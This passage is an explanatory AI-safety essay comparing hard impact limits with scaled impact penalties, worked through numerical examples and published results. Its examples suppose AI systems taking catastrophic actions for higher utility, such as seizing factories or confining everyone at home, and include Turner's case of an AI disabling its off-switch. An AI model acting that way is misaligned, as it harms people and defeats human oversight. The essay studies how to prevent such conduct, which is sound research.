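# Hard limits and scaled penalties for high-impact AI plans with very large utility

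## How do a hard limit and a scaled penalty choose a plan?

A low-impact AI is a hypothetical agent that carries out its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The article *low impact*, from the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the idea with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who sets broomsticks to fill a cauldron. The broomsticks multiply and keep pouring long after it is full. A low-impact broomstick would fill the cauldron and leave the rest of the house alone.

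Designers can restrain an AI's impact with a hard limit or a scaled penalty. A hard limit forbids every plan whose impact exceeds a fixed number, and the AI picks the best remaining plan. A scaled penalty subtracts points from each plan in proportion to its impact, so a disruptive plan can still win if it scores high enough on the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) mentions both ideas in one sentence, as a preference for small side effects or a limited "budget" of impact, but doesn't choose between them. The choice matters because the two rules can lead the same AI to pick different plans from the same options.

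### Why limit impact at all?

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts with goals that sound harmless, such as making paperclips, filtering the spam in one account, or curing one person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue these more or less as its designers intend. A very powerful one could take control of the Earth's resources to mass-produce paperclips, then start on the other planets. It could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, and eliminate the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. Each of these plans fits the goal as stated, and the disastrous paperclip plan scores far higher than the one the designers had in mind.

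Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and nobody can list everything in advance. A goal that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an AI that maximises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

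One response is to keep adding clauses. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the list has to grow with the AI's power: first it must not kill anyone, then not imprison anyone, then not reduce anyone's happiness or freedom, and so on. Taylor et al. (2016) separate research on stating the intended goal better (value specification) from research on designing an AI that avoids large side effects even though its goal is imperfect (error tolerance). Limits on impact belong to error tolerance because the designers accept that they have probably got the goal wrong and try to cap the damage.

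Measuring an AI's impact may be easier than getting its goal right, mainly because "big" may be a simpler concept than "bad", according to the Arbital article *low impact*. Which changes are bad depends on complex human values, whereas the size of a change might have a compact definition, though according to the article nobody has found one yet. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people who disagree about almost everything can still agree on size. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Overestimating impact is also a safe error, because the AI just gets less done.

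Much of this literature is about superintelligent systems, but some of the worry applies to ordinary ones. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), incidents with current AI agents happened because the agents had tools for irreversible actions, which let them send emails, execute code and modify databases. The argument in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also centres on irreversibility. Designers can often correct a badly specified goal once they see what the AI does with it, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment.

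### The two rules

A plan is a course of action the AI can choose. Its utility, u, is a number that measures how well it scores on the goal the designers gave the AI, which may differ from what people want. Its impact, I, is a non-negative number that measures how much it changes the world compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing is also a plan, called the null plan, and has zero impact. A satisfactory plan does the job well enough and does no serious harm. A catastrophe is a plan that people would regard as disastrous, whatever its utility. The allowance, R, is a positive number that the designers set.

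The rules are then:

- Hard limit: among the plans with I ≤ R, choose the one with the highest u.
- Scaled penalty: among all plans, choose the one with the highest u − I/R.

Both formulas appear in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), an AI Alignment Forum post by Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*. They need only two numbers for each plan, its utility and its impact. If two plans tie under the hard limit, which papers usually call a constraint, the AI takes the one with less impact.

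TurnTrout explains the allowance, R, with a robot that has to fetch the pinkest object it can find, where pinkness stands for utility and distance for impact. Under a hard limit, R is a search radius, and the robot takes the pinkest object inside the circle, however far away it is. Under a scaled penalty, the robot can choose an object at any distance, but each unit of distance cancels 1/R units of pinkness. Raising R can lead the robot to choose a more distant object under either rule, because it widens the circle or reduces the penalty.

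"Doing nothing" needs a definition as well. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. Turner and colleagues compare each action with a "no-op", which means doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing is never penalized. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a more obvious baseline, the state of the world when the AI started work, gives the AI a reason to interfere with other people and processes to keep things as they were.

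### One scaled penalty, three notations

The notation for the scaled penalty varies between papers. Armstrong and Levinstein write U = u − μR, where U is the total that the AI maximises. TurnTrout writes u − I/R. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward at each step, λ is the usual letter for the weight on impact. Turner and colleagues give the agent its ordinary reward minus λ times a penalty, which they first divide by a scale so that its units don't matter.

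| Source | Utility | Impact | Weight on impact | What R stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | u | R | μ | the penalty, i.e. impact itself |
| TurnTrout | u | I | 1/R | the allowance |
| Turner and colleagues | reward R(s, a) for action a in state s | penalty ÷ scale | λ | the reward function |

These are the same rule, with μ = λ = 1/R, where R is the allowance. An allowance of 4 corresponds to a scaling factor of 0.25, and the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues use by default corresponds to an allowance of about 1.5. The reinforcement-learning version applies the penalty at each step. To convert it to whole plans, TurnTrout defines utility as the total reward that the best policy collects from the starting state, and impact as the total penalty along the way before multiplication by λ. Both sums discount later steps.

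Armstrong and Levinstein use R for how disruptive a plan is, while TurnTrout's post uses it for how much impact the designer allows. From here on, R means the allowance, so a larger R gives the AI more freedom and a larger λ gives it less. TurnTrout correctly explains that the AI becomes more daring as R increases, but then mistakenly writes in a note that it becomes more cautious.

The designer has to choose the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that this weight, λ, expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the stated goal is wrong. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that an agent facing too large a λ chooses inaction to escape the penalty. He therefore raises λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to a default of 0.1, so that the agent learns the task first. If the weight is too small, as Naiff and Goel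 note, the AI may cause the high impact that the penalty was meant to prevent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, identify three design choices that are difficult in practice: the baseline, the way of measuring departures from it, and the strength of the penalty.

### An example with three plans

Suppose an AI must raise a factory's output of paperclips, and its utility ranges from 0 to 1. It can do nothing, improve the machinery, or seize every other factory in the region. Improving the machinery is the good plan. Seizing the factories would produce slightly more paperclips, but people would regard it as a catastrophe. The last two columns give each plan's score under a scaled penalty.

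| Plan | Impact I | Utility u | u − I/R at R = 2 | u − I/R at R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good plan | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Catastrophe | 3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.15 |

At R = 2, both rules choose the good plan. The hard limit excludes the catastrophe because its impact of 3 is over the limit, and the good plan has the higher utility of the two remaining plans. Under the scaled penalty, the good plan scores highest, at 0.3, and the catastrophe scores lower than doing nothing.

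At R = 4, the hard limit and the scaled penalty lead to different choices. All three plans now fall within the hard limit, where impact doesn't affect the choice, so the AI chooses the catastrophe for 0.1 more utility. Under the scaled penalty, it still chooses the good plan, which scores 0.55 to the catastrophe's 0.15. The catastrophe has two more units of impact than the good plan, which adds 0.5 to its penalty at R = 4 and outweighs the extra 0.1 utility.

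The scaled penalty is attractive because it still leads the AI to a sensible plan when the designer sets the allowance somewhat too high, whereas the hard limit leads to a disaster. But this protection depends as much on the numbers as on the rule. If the good plan had scored only 0.3, its total at R = 4 would have been 0.05, and the AI would have chosen the catastrophe under the scaled penalty too. Even with the original numbers, a large enough R would have the same effect.

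The units of utility also matter. Multiplying every utility in the table by ten doesn't change the plans, or the AI's choices under the hard limit, which compares utilities only with one another. But under the scaled penalty at R = 4, the good plan now gets 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 and the catastrophe gets 9 − 0.75 = 8.25, so the AI chooses the catastrophe. TurnTrout proves that multiplying all utilities by a positive constant never affects the choice under a hard limit, while under a scaled penalty the designer has to multiply the impacts by the same constant to keep the choices unchanged. This is because the hard limit's R is an amount of impact, while the scaled penalty's R is an amount of impact per unit of utility. Comparing the two rules at "the same R" therefore only makes sense once the scale of utility is fixed.

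### What both rules assume, and where the dispute begins

Neither rule can prevent a catastrophe that the measure rates as low-impact. If the measure gave the seizure of the factories an impact of 0.5 instead of 3, the AI would choose it at R = 2 under both rules, because it would have more utility and less impact than the good plan. Everything that follows assumes a measure that rates catastrophes as high-impact and at least some satisfactory plans as low-impact. Building such a measure is a separate, unsolved problem. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of how one could fail. If impact were measured by mass displaced, a slight shift in the planets' orbits over a billion years would have a far larger impact than the killing of every human being.

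Given such a measure, TurnTrout preferred the scaled penalty in a February 2020 post because it tends to delay the selection of catastrophes until R is larger and because it captures diminishing returns. Donald Hobson objected in the comments that a plan with enormous impact may have a utility so much larger that it wins despite the penalty, and said he would prefer a constraint. TurnTrout replied that utility has an upper bound.

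## Can a plan with enormous utility outweigh its penalty?

In his comment on TurnTrout's post, Hobson gave the example of a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He guessed that such a plan would involve taking over the universe and then doing something that scores extremely well, and he didn't want the AI to carry it out. A scaled penalty barely lowers the plan's score. With an allowance of R = 1, the score is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ − 10⁵⁰, far higher than the 0 for doing nothing.

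### How small would the allowance have to be?

If doing nothing scores 0, a plan beats it when u − I/R > 0, or equivalently when R > I/u. For Hobson's plan, I/u is 10⁵⁰ divided by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁹⁵⁰. To keep the AI from preferring the plan to doing nothing, the designer would have to set R at or below 10⁻⁹⁵⁰, so that each unit of impact cancels at least 10⁹⁵⁰ units of utility. A hard limit excludes the plan whenever R is below 10⁵⁰.

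A safe allowance exists under the scaled penalty. TurnTrout notes that when R is small enough, the AI prefers a plan with a utility of 0 and an impact of 0.99 to one with a utility of a billion and an impact of 1. In that case, R has to be below 10⁻¹¹. For any finite list of plans, some R is low enough to restrict the AI to the plans with the least impact. But an AI restricted that tightly doesn't do anything useful.

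To see this, add an ordinary plan with an impact of 1 and a utility of 10. It beats doing nothing only when R is above 0.1, and by then Hobson's plan has been winning since 10⁻⁹⁵⁰. The AI's choices are:

| Allowance R | Choice under a scaled penalty | Choice under a hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁹⁵⁰ | Null plan | Null plan |
| Between 10⁻⁹⁵⁰ and 1 | Catastrophe | Null plan |
| Between 1 and 10⁵⁰ | Catastrophe | Ordinary plan |
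| Above 10⁵⁰ | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Under the scaled penalty, the AI never chooses the ordinary plan, whatever the designer does with R.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, far too few to make Hobson's 10¹⁰⁰⁰ paperclips. But the objection still holds with smaller numbers, as long as the catastrophe offers more utility per unit of impact than the ordinary plan, which offers 10. A catastrophe that makes 10⁵² paperclips with an impact of 10⁵⁰ offers 100. The AI would choose it at any R above 0.01, and again it would never choose the ordinary plan. This could happen whenever the measure of impact grows more slowly than the number of paperclips.

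Making the penalty steeper doesn't remove the problem. If the designer subtracts I²/R instead of I/R, the value of R above which Hobson's plan beats doing nothing only rises from 10⁻⁹⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. Raising impact to the twentieth power would work for this list, because the AI would then choose the ordinary plan for values of R between 0.1 and about 1. But the AI would again choose a plan with the same impact as Hobson's if its utility were 10²⁰⁰⁰. As long as the penalty for a given impact is finite, a large enough utility will outweigh it. A penalty that becomes infinite above a certain impact avoids this, but it is equivalent to a hard limit.

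Another, more basic reason to share Hobson's worry is that a scaled penalty allows a plan more impact the better it scores on a goal that the designers themselves suspect is wrong. If a mistake in the goal makes a disastrous plan look enormously valuable, the same mistake offsets the penalty for the plan's impact. Under a hard limit, utility only ranks the plans that are already within the limit, so no error in u can let a high-impact plan through.

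### What does a bound on utility achieve?

TurnTrout's reply began with the statement that utility lies between 0 and 1. This gives the scaled penalty a limit of its own, and the proof takes two lines. The null plan is always available and has no impact, so any plan that the AI selects must score at least as well as the null plan:

u − I/R ≥ u_null, and therefore I ≤ R(u − u_null) ≤ R.

The last step holds because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The AI therefore never selects a plan with an impact above R, just as it never would under a hard limit with the same R.

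The scaled penalty is stricter than the hard limit here, because the impact it allows depends on what the plan achieves. A plan with a utility only 0.2 higher than doing nothing can have an impact of at most 0.2R. In the factory example, seizing the other factories had a utility of 0.9, so at R = 2 the AI would have accepted an impact of at most 1.8, but the actual impact was 3.

If utility runs from 0 to some other maximum M, the same proof gives I ≤ R × M. This explains what went wrong in Hobson's example. With M = 10¹⁰⁰⁰, even an allowance of R = 10⁻⁹⁵⁰ permits an impact of up to 10⁵⁰.

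The proof needs a lower bound on utility as well as an upper bound. Suppose the AI's goal is to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. If doing nothing scores −10¹⁰⁰⁰, a plan that scores 1 gains more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ over doing nothing, and the AI will tolerate almost any impact to get it. Keeping utility between 0 and 1 prevents this by setting both bounds.

In 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein already wanted the utility u to be bounded, so that the AI wouldn't accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain in utility. They put no bound on the penalty, which keeps growing with the AI's impact. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a forum post about the same approach, also assumes bounded utility and treats the remaining problem as how to weight utility against the penalty.

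The proof needs a small correction because their baseline is the world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. A world with a running but idle AI may differ slightly from that baseline, so doing nothing may have some impact. The limit then becomes that impact plus R. This hardly matters if an idle AI changes very little, but it could matter if people react strongly to the AI's mere existence.

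A limit of R is also useless if no plan can exceed it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, as one option, measuring impact by the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any outcome, where outcomes are described by many chosen variables. A probability can't change by more than 1, so every plan has an impact of at most 1 on this measure, although they say that the penalty has no bound. If utility also runs from 0 to 1, the built-in limit excludes plans only if R is below 1. The designer therefore still has to know what the impact numbers mean, even when utility is bounded.

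### An earlier proof

Turner (2018) proved a version of the built-in limit in Corollary 1 of *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He measured an action's impact by how much it changes the AI's ability to achieve a range of goals. This measure also gives a single action an impact between 0 and 1, so he defined the allowance relative to a small reference action, such as using a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The AI estimates the reference action's impact, and the designer allows it N times that impact.

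According to the corollary, the AI never selects an action whose impact exceeds this allowance. The penalty is the impact divided by the allowance, so it is above 1 for such an action. Utility is at most 1, so utility minus penalty is negative. Doing nothing has no penalty and a utility of at least 0, so it scores higher. Because the AI acts step by step, Turner also had to show that a later action can't cancel an earlier penalty. Each penalty is a sum of absolute values, so adding another never reduces the total penalty.

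In one of Turner's examples, a person is about to switch the AI off, and the AI can only reach its goal by disabling the switch. Reaching the goal is worth 1. Disabling the switch has an impact of 0.95, which is divided by an allowance of 0.5 to give a penalty of 1.9, so the AI lets the person switch it off. Because utility is bounded between 0 and 1, no goal could outweigh that penalty. Turner adds that the bound also protects the AI from Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates the decision.

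### Dividing by a large number doesn't help

The easiest way to put utility on a scale from 0 to 1 is to divide it by its maximum. Suppose the designer divides every utility in Hobson's example by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The catastrophe then has a utility of 1 but still has an impact of 10⁵⁰, so the AI won't choose it until R reaches 10⁵⁰, which seems to answer Hobson completely.

But the division also reduces the ordinary plan's utility from 10 to 10⁻⁹⁹⁹. That plan has an impact of 1, so it doesn't beat doing nothing until R exceeds 10⁹⁹⁹, and the AI prefers the catastrophe well before then. The division multiplies every threshold by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ without changing their order, so as R increases, the AI still switches directly from doing nothing to the catastrophe and never chooses the ordinary plan.

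A designer who raised R gradually would get no warning. If she started at R = 1 and kept doubling it, the AI would do nothing after each of the first 166 doublings and choose the catastrophe after the next one. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar danger, in which a designer weakens the penalty a million times without any effect, and the next step takes the AI past every safe plan to a dangerous one. They were worried about how little anyone knows about the right weight. In the rescaled example, knowing more wouldn't help, because no weight makes the AI choose the ordinary plan.

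TurnTrout's own Proposition 12, which concerns rescaling utilities and impacts together, supports this criticism. TurnTrout concludes from it that, for a scaled penalty, one can restrict utility to the range from 0 to 1 "WLOG" (without loss of generality). The restriction therefore doesn't rule out any finite list of plans, including Hobson's, so meeting it can't be what makes a list safe.

The bound makes R easier to interpret, since R becomes the largest impact the AI will accept. But whether the AI does anything useful before it reaches a catastrophe depends on where the plans lie between 0 and 1. TurnTrout also replied that all is well if the conditions hold for his Theorem 11, which guarantees a safety margin. Those conditions depend on the plans' positions, and the rescaled example doesn't meet them.

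### Utility that levels off

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a bounded utility for which performance close to the maximum is "not too difficult to obtain". A satisfactory plan should already score near the maximum, so that a catastrophic plan could add little utility.

The formula u = x/(x + k) can do this, where x is the raw score (say, the number of paperclips) and k is a number the designer chooses. Utility starts at 0, reaches 0.5 when x equals k, and approaches 1 without reaching it. The table below applies the formula to Hobson's plan and the ordinary plan with two values of k. Hobson's plan has a raw score of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and an impact of 10⁵⁰, while the ordinary plan has a raw score of 10 and an impact of 1, as before.

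| | k = 10 | k = 10⁹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the ordinary plan | 0.5 | about 10⁻⁸⁹⁹ |
| Utility of the catastrophe | just under 1 | just under 1 |
| Ordinary plan beats doing nothing above | R = 2 | R ≈ 10⁸⁹⁹ |
| Catastrophe beats doing nothing above | R ≈ 10⁵⁰ | R ≈ 10⁵⁰ |
| Plans selected as R grows | null, ordinary, catastrophe | null, catastrophe |

Both versions keep utility below 1 and rank the plans in the same order. With k = 10, the AI chooses the ordinary plan from R = 2 up to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is twice the allowance at which a hard limit would permit the catastrophe. With k = 10⁹⁰⁰, the formula is nearly a straight line over the range that matters to the designer, so it does little more than divide utility by a large number, and the AI never chooses the ordinary plan.

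The designer doesn't need to get k exactly right in this example, because any k below about 10⁵¹ leaves some range of R in which the AI chooses the ordinary plan. As before, the ordinary plan has to offer more utility per unit of impact than the catastrophe. The catastrophe's utility can't exceed 1, so if the catastrophe has a thousand times the impact of the ordinary plan, the ordinary plan is sure to meet this condition if its utility is above 0.001.

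It's better still if the ordinary plan scores close to 1. The proof of the built-in limit compared the selected plan with doing nothing, but the same comparison works with a satisfactory plan that has utility u_s and impact I_s. Any plan that the AI selects instead must satisfy

I − I_s ≤ R(u − u_s) ≤ R(1 − u_s).

If the satisfactory plan scores 0.5, the AI will accept up to 0.5R of additional impact to do better, but if the plan scores 0.99, it will accept at most 0.01R. I think this limit is the main substance of Armstrong and Levinstein's condition, and it protects much more strongly than the bound alone.

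In principle, a designer could get the same result by steepening the penalty instead of levelling off the utility. TurnTrout leaves it as an exercise to show that, for any change to the utilities that keeps their order, some change to the impacts that keeps their order leads to the same choices at every R. In practice, a designer who steepens the penalty would have to know how large the utilities of catastrophic plans can get, as the example with the twentieth power showed, whereas a utility that levels off deals with all of those plans at once.

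Dividing the utility by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ or applying x/(x + k) doesn't affect a hard limit, because both keep the plans in the same order. Hobson's case for preferring a constraint is therefore weaker but still holds, since the scaled penalty can handle his example only if the designer first transforms the utility sensibly.

### Which goals can level off?

Some goals have a natural limit on utility. If an AI's utility is the share of spam it removes from one account, its utility can't exceed 1. Suppose a good filter removes 99.9% of the spam. Shutting down the internet would remove the last 0.1%, but the AI would accept at most 0.001R of additional impact to do that. The goal "make paperclips" has no such limit unless the designer adds one, for example by asking for a thousand paperclips.

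Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* makes a similar distinction, defining a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible isn't a task, because the goal includes paperclips anywhere in space and at any time in the future. Filling a cauldron by 1 p.m. seems to be a task. In the article's example, an enchanted broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then, which should take only a few buckets of water.

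Even so, the broomstick might flood the workshop, because a ceiling on utility doesn't give an AI a reason to stop if it can always get a little closer to the ceiling. The broomstick maximises its *expected* utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1, since the broomstick's cameras might be faulty or its memory might be wrong. Another bucket always makes success very slightly more likely, so the broomstick keeps pouring.

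A scaled penalty gives the broomstick a reason to stop. If it is already 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, more water can add at most 0.001 to its expected utility. It stops when the next bucket's impact divided by R is greater than the gain in probability. Under a hard limit, the broomstick would keep pouring as long as its impact stayed within R, because no penalty would offset even a small gain.

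Arbital's remedy is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 and then do no more. The broomstick then has no reason to keep pouring, but a plan that floods the workshop also qualifies. So does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after 1 p.m., because nothing after that time counts. A limit on impact is still needed to separate these plans from the good one. In an example from *low impact*, an AI told to paint all cars pink likewise shouldn't use self-replicating machines that keep running after the last car is painted.

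However, the ceiling also makes each further gain count for less. Take an AI whose goal is to cure patients, with k = 10 and x as the number it cures. The first patient adds about 0.09 to its utility, and the thousandth adds about 0.00001, roughly 9,000 times less. An AI that could cure the thousandth patient with very little additional impact might still not do it. That is fine if the designer wanted ten cures, but it defeats the purpose if she wanted to end the disease, because the thousandth patient then matters to her as much as the first.

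A designer can recover some of the lost value by giving the AI one limited task after another. *Task AGI* argues that this also has safety advantages, because the AI can ask its user about unclear cases before and during a task and needs only as much power as the task requires. The article contrasts such an AI with a "Sovereign", which acts on open-ended goals and would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A designer who sets a ceiling still gives up whatever only a Sovereign could achieve.

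The ceiling also has to apply to the AI's subprocesses. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. That goal is open-ended even if the AI's main task is modest.

Finally, someone has to decide in advance how much is enough, and how precise that decision must be depends on the catastrophe. In Hobson's example, k could be anything up to about 10⁵¹. But suppose the catastrophe has only three times the impact of an ordinary plan that makes ten paperclips, and makes so many paperclips that its utility is almost 1. The ordinary plan then needs a utility above one third, so k has to be below 20. A designer who expected to need 25 paperclips rather than ten, and set k to 25, would have an AI that goes directly from doing nothing to the catastrophe.

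## Which plans does each rule select as more impact is allowed?

Whether an AI stops at a good plan before it reaches a catastrophe depends on how the plans compare in impact and utility. On a graph with impact on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, each plan is a point, and the null plan is on the left edge because it has no impact. The designer starts with an allowance R close to zero and gradually raises it.

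TurnTrout proves that under both rules, as the allowed impact increases, the AI starts with the best of the lowest-impact plans, never returns to a plan it has left, and ends with the highest-utility plan. A low-impact AI is therefore an ordinary maximiser once R is large enough. The rules differ in which plans the AI chooses along the way.

### Raising a hard limit

On the graph, a hard limit is a vertical line at impact R. The AI chooses the highest point on the line or to its left. As R increases, the line moves right, and the AI switches plans whenever the line reaches a point higher than all the earlier ones.

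The hard limit never selects a plan if another plan has more utility and no more impact, or the same utility and less impact. It selects every other plan at some point, starting when R equals the plan's own impact. Researchers in multi-objective optimization, which deals with choices between competing goals, call these plans the Pareto front and the hard limit the ε-constraint method. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits the method to Haimes and colleagues in 1971, and explains that varying the limit can trace the whole front, whatever its shape.

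Naiff and Goel take the term "efficient frontier" from economics, where it describes the trade-off between risk and return, and suggest that an AI plausibly shouldn't choose any plan off this frontier. Apart from exact ties, the AI chooses only plans on the frontier under either rule, but under a scaled penalty it never chooses some of them.

### Raising the allowance under a scaled penalty

Under a scaled penalty, all plans with the same score u − I/R lie on a straight line with slope 1/R. The AI chooses the first plan that a ruler held at that slope would touch if it were lowered from above all the points. When R is small, the ruler is steep and touches the null plan first. As R increases, the ruler flattens and first touches points further to the right.

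Under the scaled penalty, the AI can choose only plans on the *upper concave envelope*, the shape of a string pulled tight over the points from the null plan to the plan with the highest utility. The string never gets steeper from left to right. The AI doesn't choose a plan below the string at any R. A plan on a straight stretch between two others ties with both at a single value of R and loses to one or the other at every other value.

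TurnTrout's Theorem 4 gives the value of R at which the AI switches. Suppose a second plan has more utility than the first and at least as much impact. The AI prefers the second plan when

u′ − I′/R > u − I/R.

Collecting the utilities on one side gives u′ − u > (I′ − I)/R, and therefore

R > (I′ − I)/(u′ − u).

The right-hand side is the additional impact per unit of additional utility. On the graph, it is 1 divided by the slope of the line between the two points. To work out the order of selection, a designer starts at the null plan, calculates this ratio for every plan with more utility, and takes the plan with the lowest ratio. She then repeats this from each plan she takes until no plan has more utility.

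### Why each further deal is worse than the last

TurnTrout illustrates this with a person choosing a job, where the money earned is utility and the hours worked are impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden pays $15 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. The person values an hour of free time at 1/R, so a larger R means that the person values free time less. The last three columns show the pay minus the value of the hours worked.

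| Job | Hours | Pay | Hour worth $25 | Hour worth $11.25 | Hour worth $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lawn | 1 | $20 | −$5 | $8.75 | $14 |
| Garden | 1 | $15 | −$10 | $3.75 | $9 |
| Newspapers | 4 | $45 | −$55 | $0 | $21 |

The person never chooses the garden because the lawn pays more for the same time. The newspaper route pays $25 more than the lawn but takes three more hours, so the extra time earns only $8.33 an hour. The person should therefore switch from the lawn to the newspapers when an hour is worth less than $8.33, or equivalently when R exceeds 3/25. The switch doesn't happen at $11.25 an hour, the route's average pay, because the lawn is still clearly better at that value.

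By Theorem 8, once the AI has taken the best deal, every later deal always looks worse than it did before. Going from no job to the newspaper route amounts to taking the lawn's hour at $20 and then three more hours at $8.33, for an average of $11.25 an hour. Since the first hour pays more than the average, the other three must pay less. The same argument works for any three plans if the AI moves to the second before the third would have become worthwhile.

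A designer can therefore tell from a plan's impact alone at what point the AI would start choosing it under a hard limit, but under a scaled penalty she also has to know which plan the AI would switch from. TurnTrout concedes that this seems inconvenient, since finding the exact value of R requires working out the whole sequence of plans up to that point.

### Whatever a scaled penalty selects, some hard limit selects too

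By TurnTrout's Lemma 3, if the AI chooses a plan under a scaled penalty, it also chooses that plan under a hard limit set at exactly the plan's impact. Any other plan within the limit would have had no larger a penalty, so if it had more utility, it would already have won under the scaled penalty. The same is true of a plan with equal utility and less impact.

The two rules also select these plans in the same order as more impact is allowed. TurnTrout concludes that if no catastrophe comes before a given plan under a hard limit, none comes before it under a scaled penalty either. This is reassuring only if the scaled penalty ever selects that plan.

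Another advantage of the scaled penalty, which also follows from Lemma 3, is that the AI may skip some catastrophes entirely. In the factory example, improving the machinery is at (1, 0.8) and seizing the other factories is at (3, 0.9). Suppose the AI can also build a second factory, a harmless but disruptive plan with an impact of 4 and a utility of 0.98. Under a hard limit, the AI seizes the other factories whenever R is at least 3 and below 4. Under a scaled penalty, it switches directly from improving the machinery to building the second factory at R ≈ 16.7, so it never seizes the other factories.

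The lemma is a special case of a theorem in operations research. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) gives a method for dividing limited resources among activities to get the highest payoff. The method multiplies the amount of each resource used by a number called a Lagrange multiplier, then subtracts the total, as a penalty, from the payoff. When impact is the only resource, the multiplier is λ, or 1/R. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) restates Everett's "Main Theorem": an option that maximises payoff minus penalty also has the highest payoff of all the options that use no more of any resource than it does. The theorem holds for any payoffs, resources and set of options.

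Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is the best for the resources it uses. A plan can meet this standard and still be catastrophic. Everett also acknowledged that the method doesn't find a solution to every problem. For example, there may be no penalty multiplier that selects the best plan with an impact of at most 4. Brooks and Geoffrion write that suitable multipliers don't exist for many problems of practical interest.

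Others soon examined this gap. A contribution to *Letters to the Editor* (1965) in *Operations Research* disputed the "fail-safe" label by describing simple cases in which the problem is easy to solve at any one price, but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation of the solution. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* studied problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, such as which investments to fund. It found that prices lead to an optimum only if that optimum is a corner (extreme point) of the relevant convex set. In the graph of plans, the corners are the points where the string bends.

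The same thing happens in data compression, where engineers have to keep distortion low without using too many bits. USC's *Comparison of Lagrangian and Dynamic Programming Approaches* describes a setting that fits the bit budget and has less distortion than any setting within that budget that a scaled penalty on bits can select. The extra distortion from using a penalty is often small when there are many options along the envelope, and can be larger when there are few. An AI may have an enormous number of plans, but this helps only if enough of the plans near the envelope are satisfactory.

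### Where the scaled penalty leaves more room for error

In the original factory example, with three plans, the string bends at the good plan. The slope from doing nothing to improving the machinery is 0.8, and from there to seizing the factories it is only 0.05. Each rule leads the AI through all three plans, but at different values of R:

| | Good plan from | Catastrophe from | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
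| Hard limit | R = 1 | R = 3 | 3 |
| Scaled penalty | R = 1/0.8 = 1.25 | R = 2/0.1 = 20 | 16 |

Under the scaled penalty, a designer can raise R to almost 16 times the lowest value at which the AI does something useful before the AI chooses the catastrophe. Under the hard limit, tripling that lowest value is enough to make the AI choose the catastrophe. The ratio is the right comparison because R has different units under the two rules and the designer doesn't usually know in advance where the useful range begins.

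The hard limit does worse because the AI will use up any spare allowance for even the smallest gain. If seizing the factories added only 0.000001 to utility, the AI would still do it at R = 3 under a hard limit, but not until R = 2,000,000 under a scaled penalty.

### A good plan that no scaling factor selects

The opposite can happen when good plans achieve little. Suppose a city gives an AI the goal of preventing road deaths, with utility equal to the share of deaths it prevents. Redesigning the most dangerous junctions has an impact of 4 and prevents 30% of the deaths. Confining everyone to their homes has an impact of 10 and prevents all of them. The three plans are:

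- null plan: impact 0, utility 0
- good plan: impact 4, utility 0.3
- catastrophe: impact 10, utility 1

Utility is bounded between 0 and 1, as TurnTrout's reply to Hobson requires, and the catastrophe has a much higher measured impact than the good plan. Under a hard limit, the AI redesigns the junctions when R is at least 4 and below 10. Under a scaled penalty, no value of R makes it redesign the junctions. It does nothing until R exceeds 10, then confines everyone, because the catastrophe now scores higher than doing nothing. The good plan doesn't beat doing nothing until R exceeds 4/0.3, or about 13.3. At that point the catastrophe already scores 0.25, and its lead over the good plan grows as R increases.

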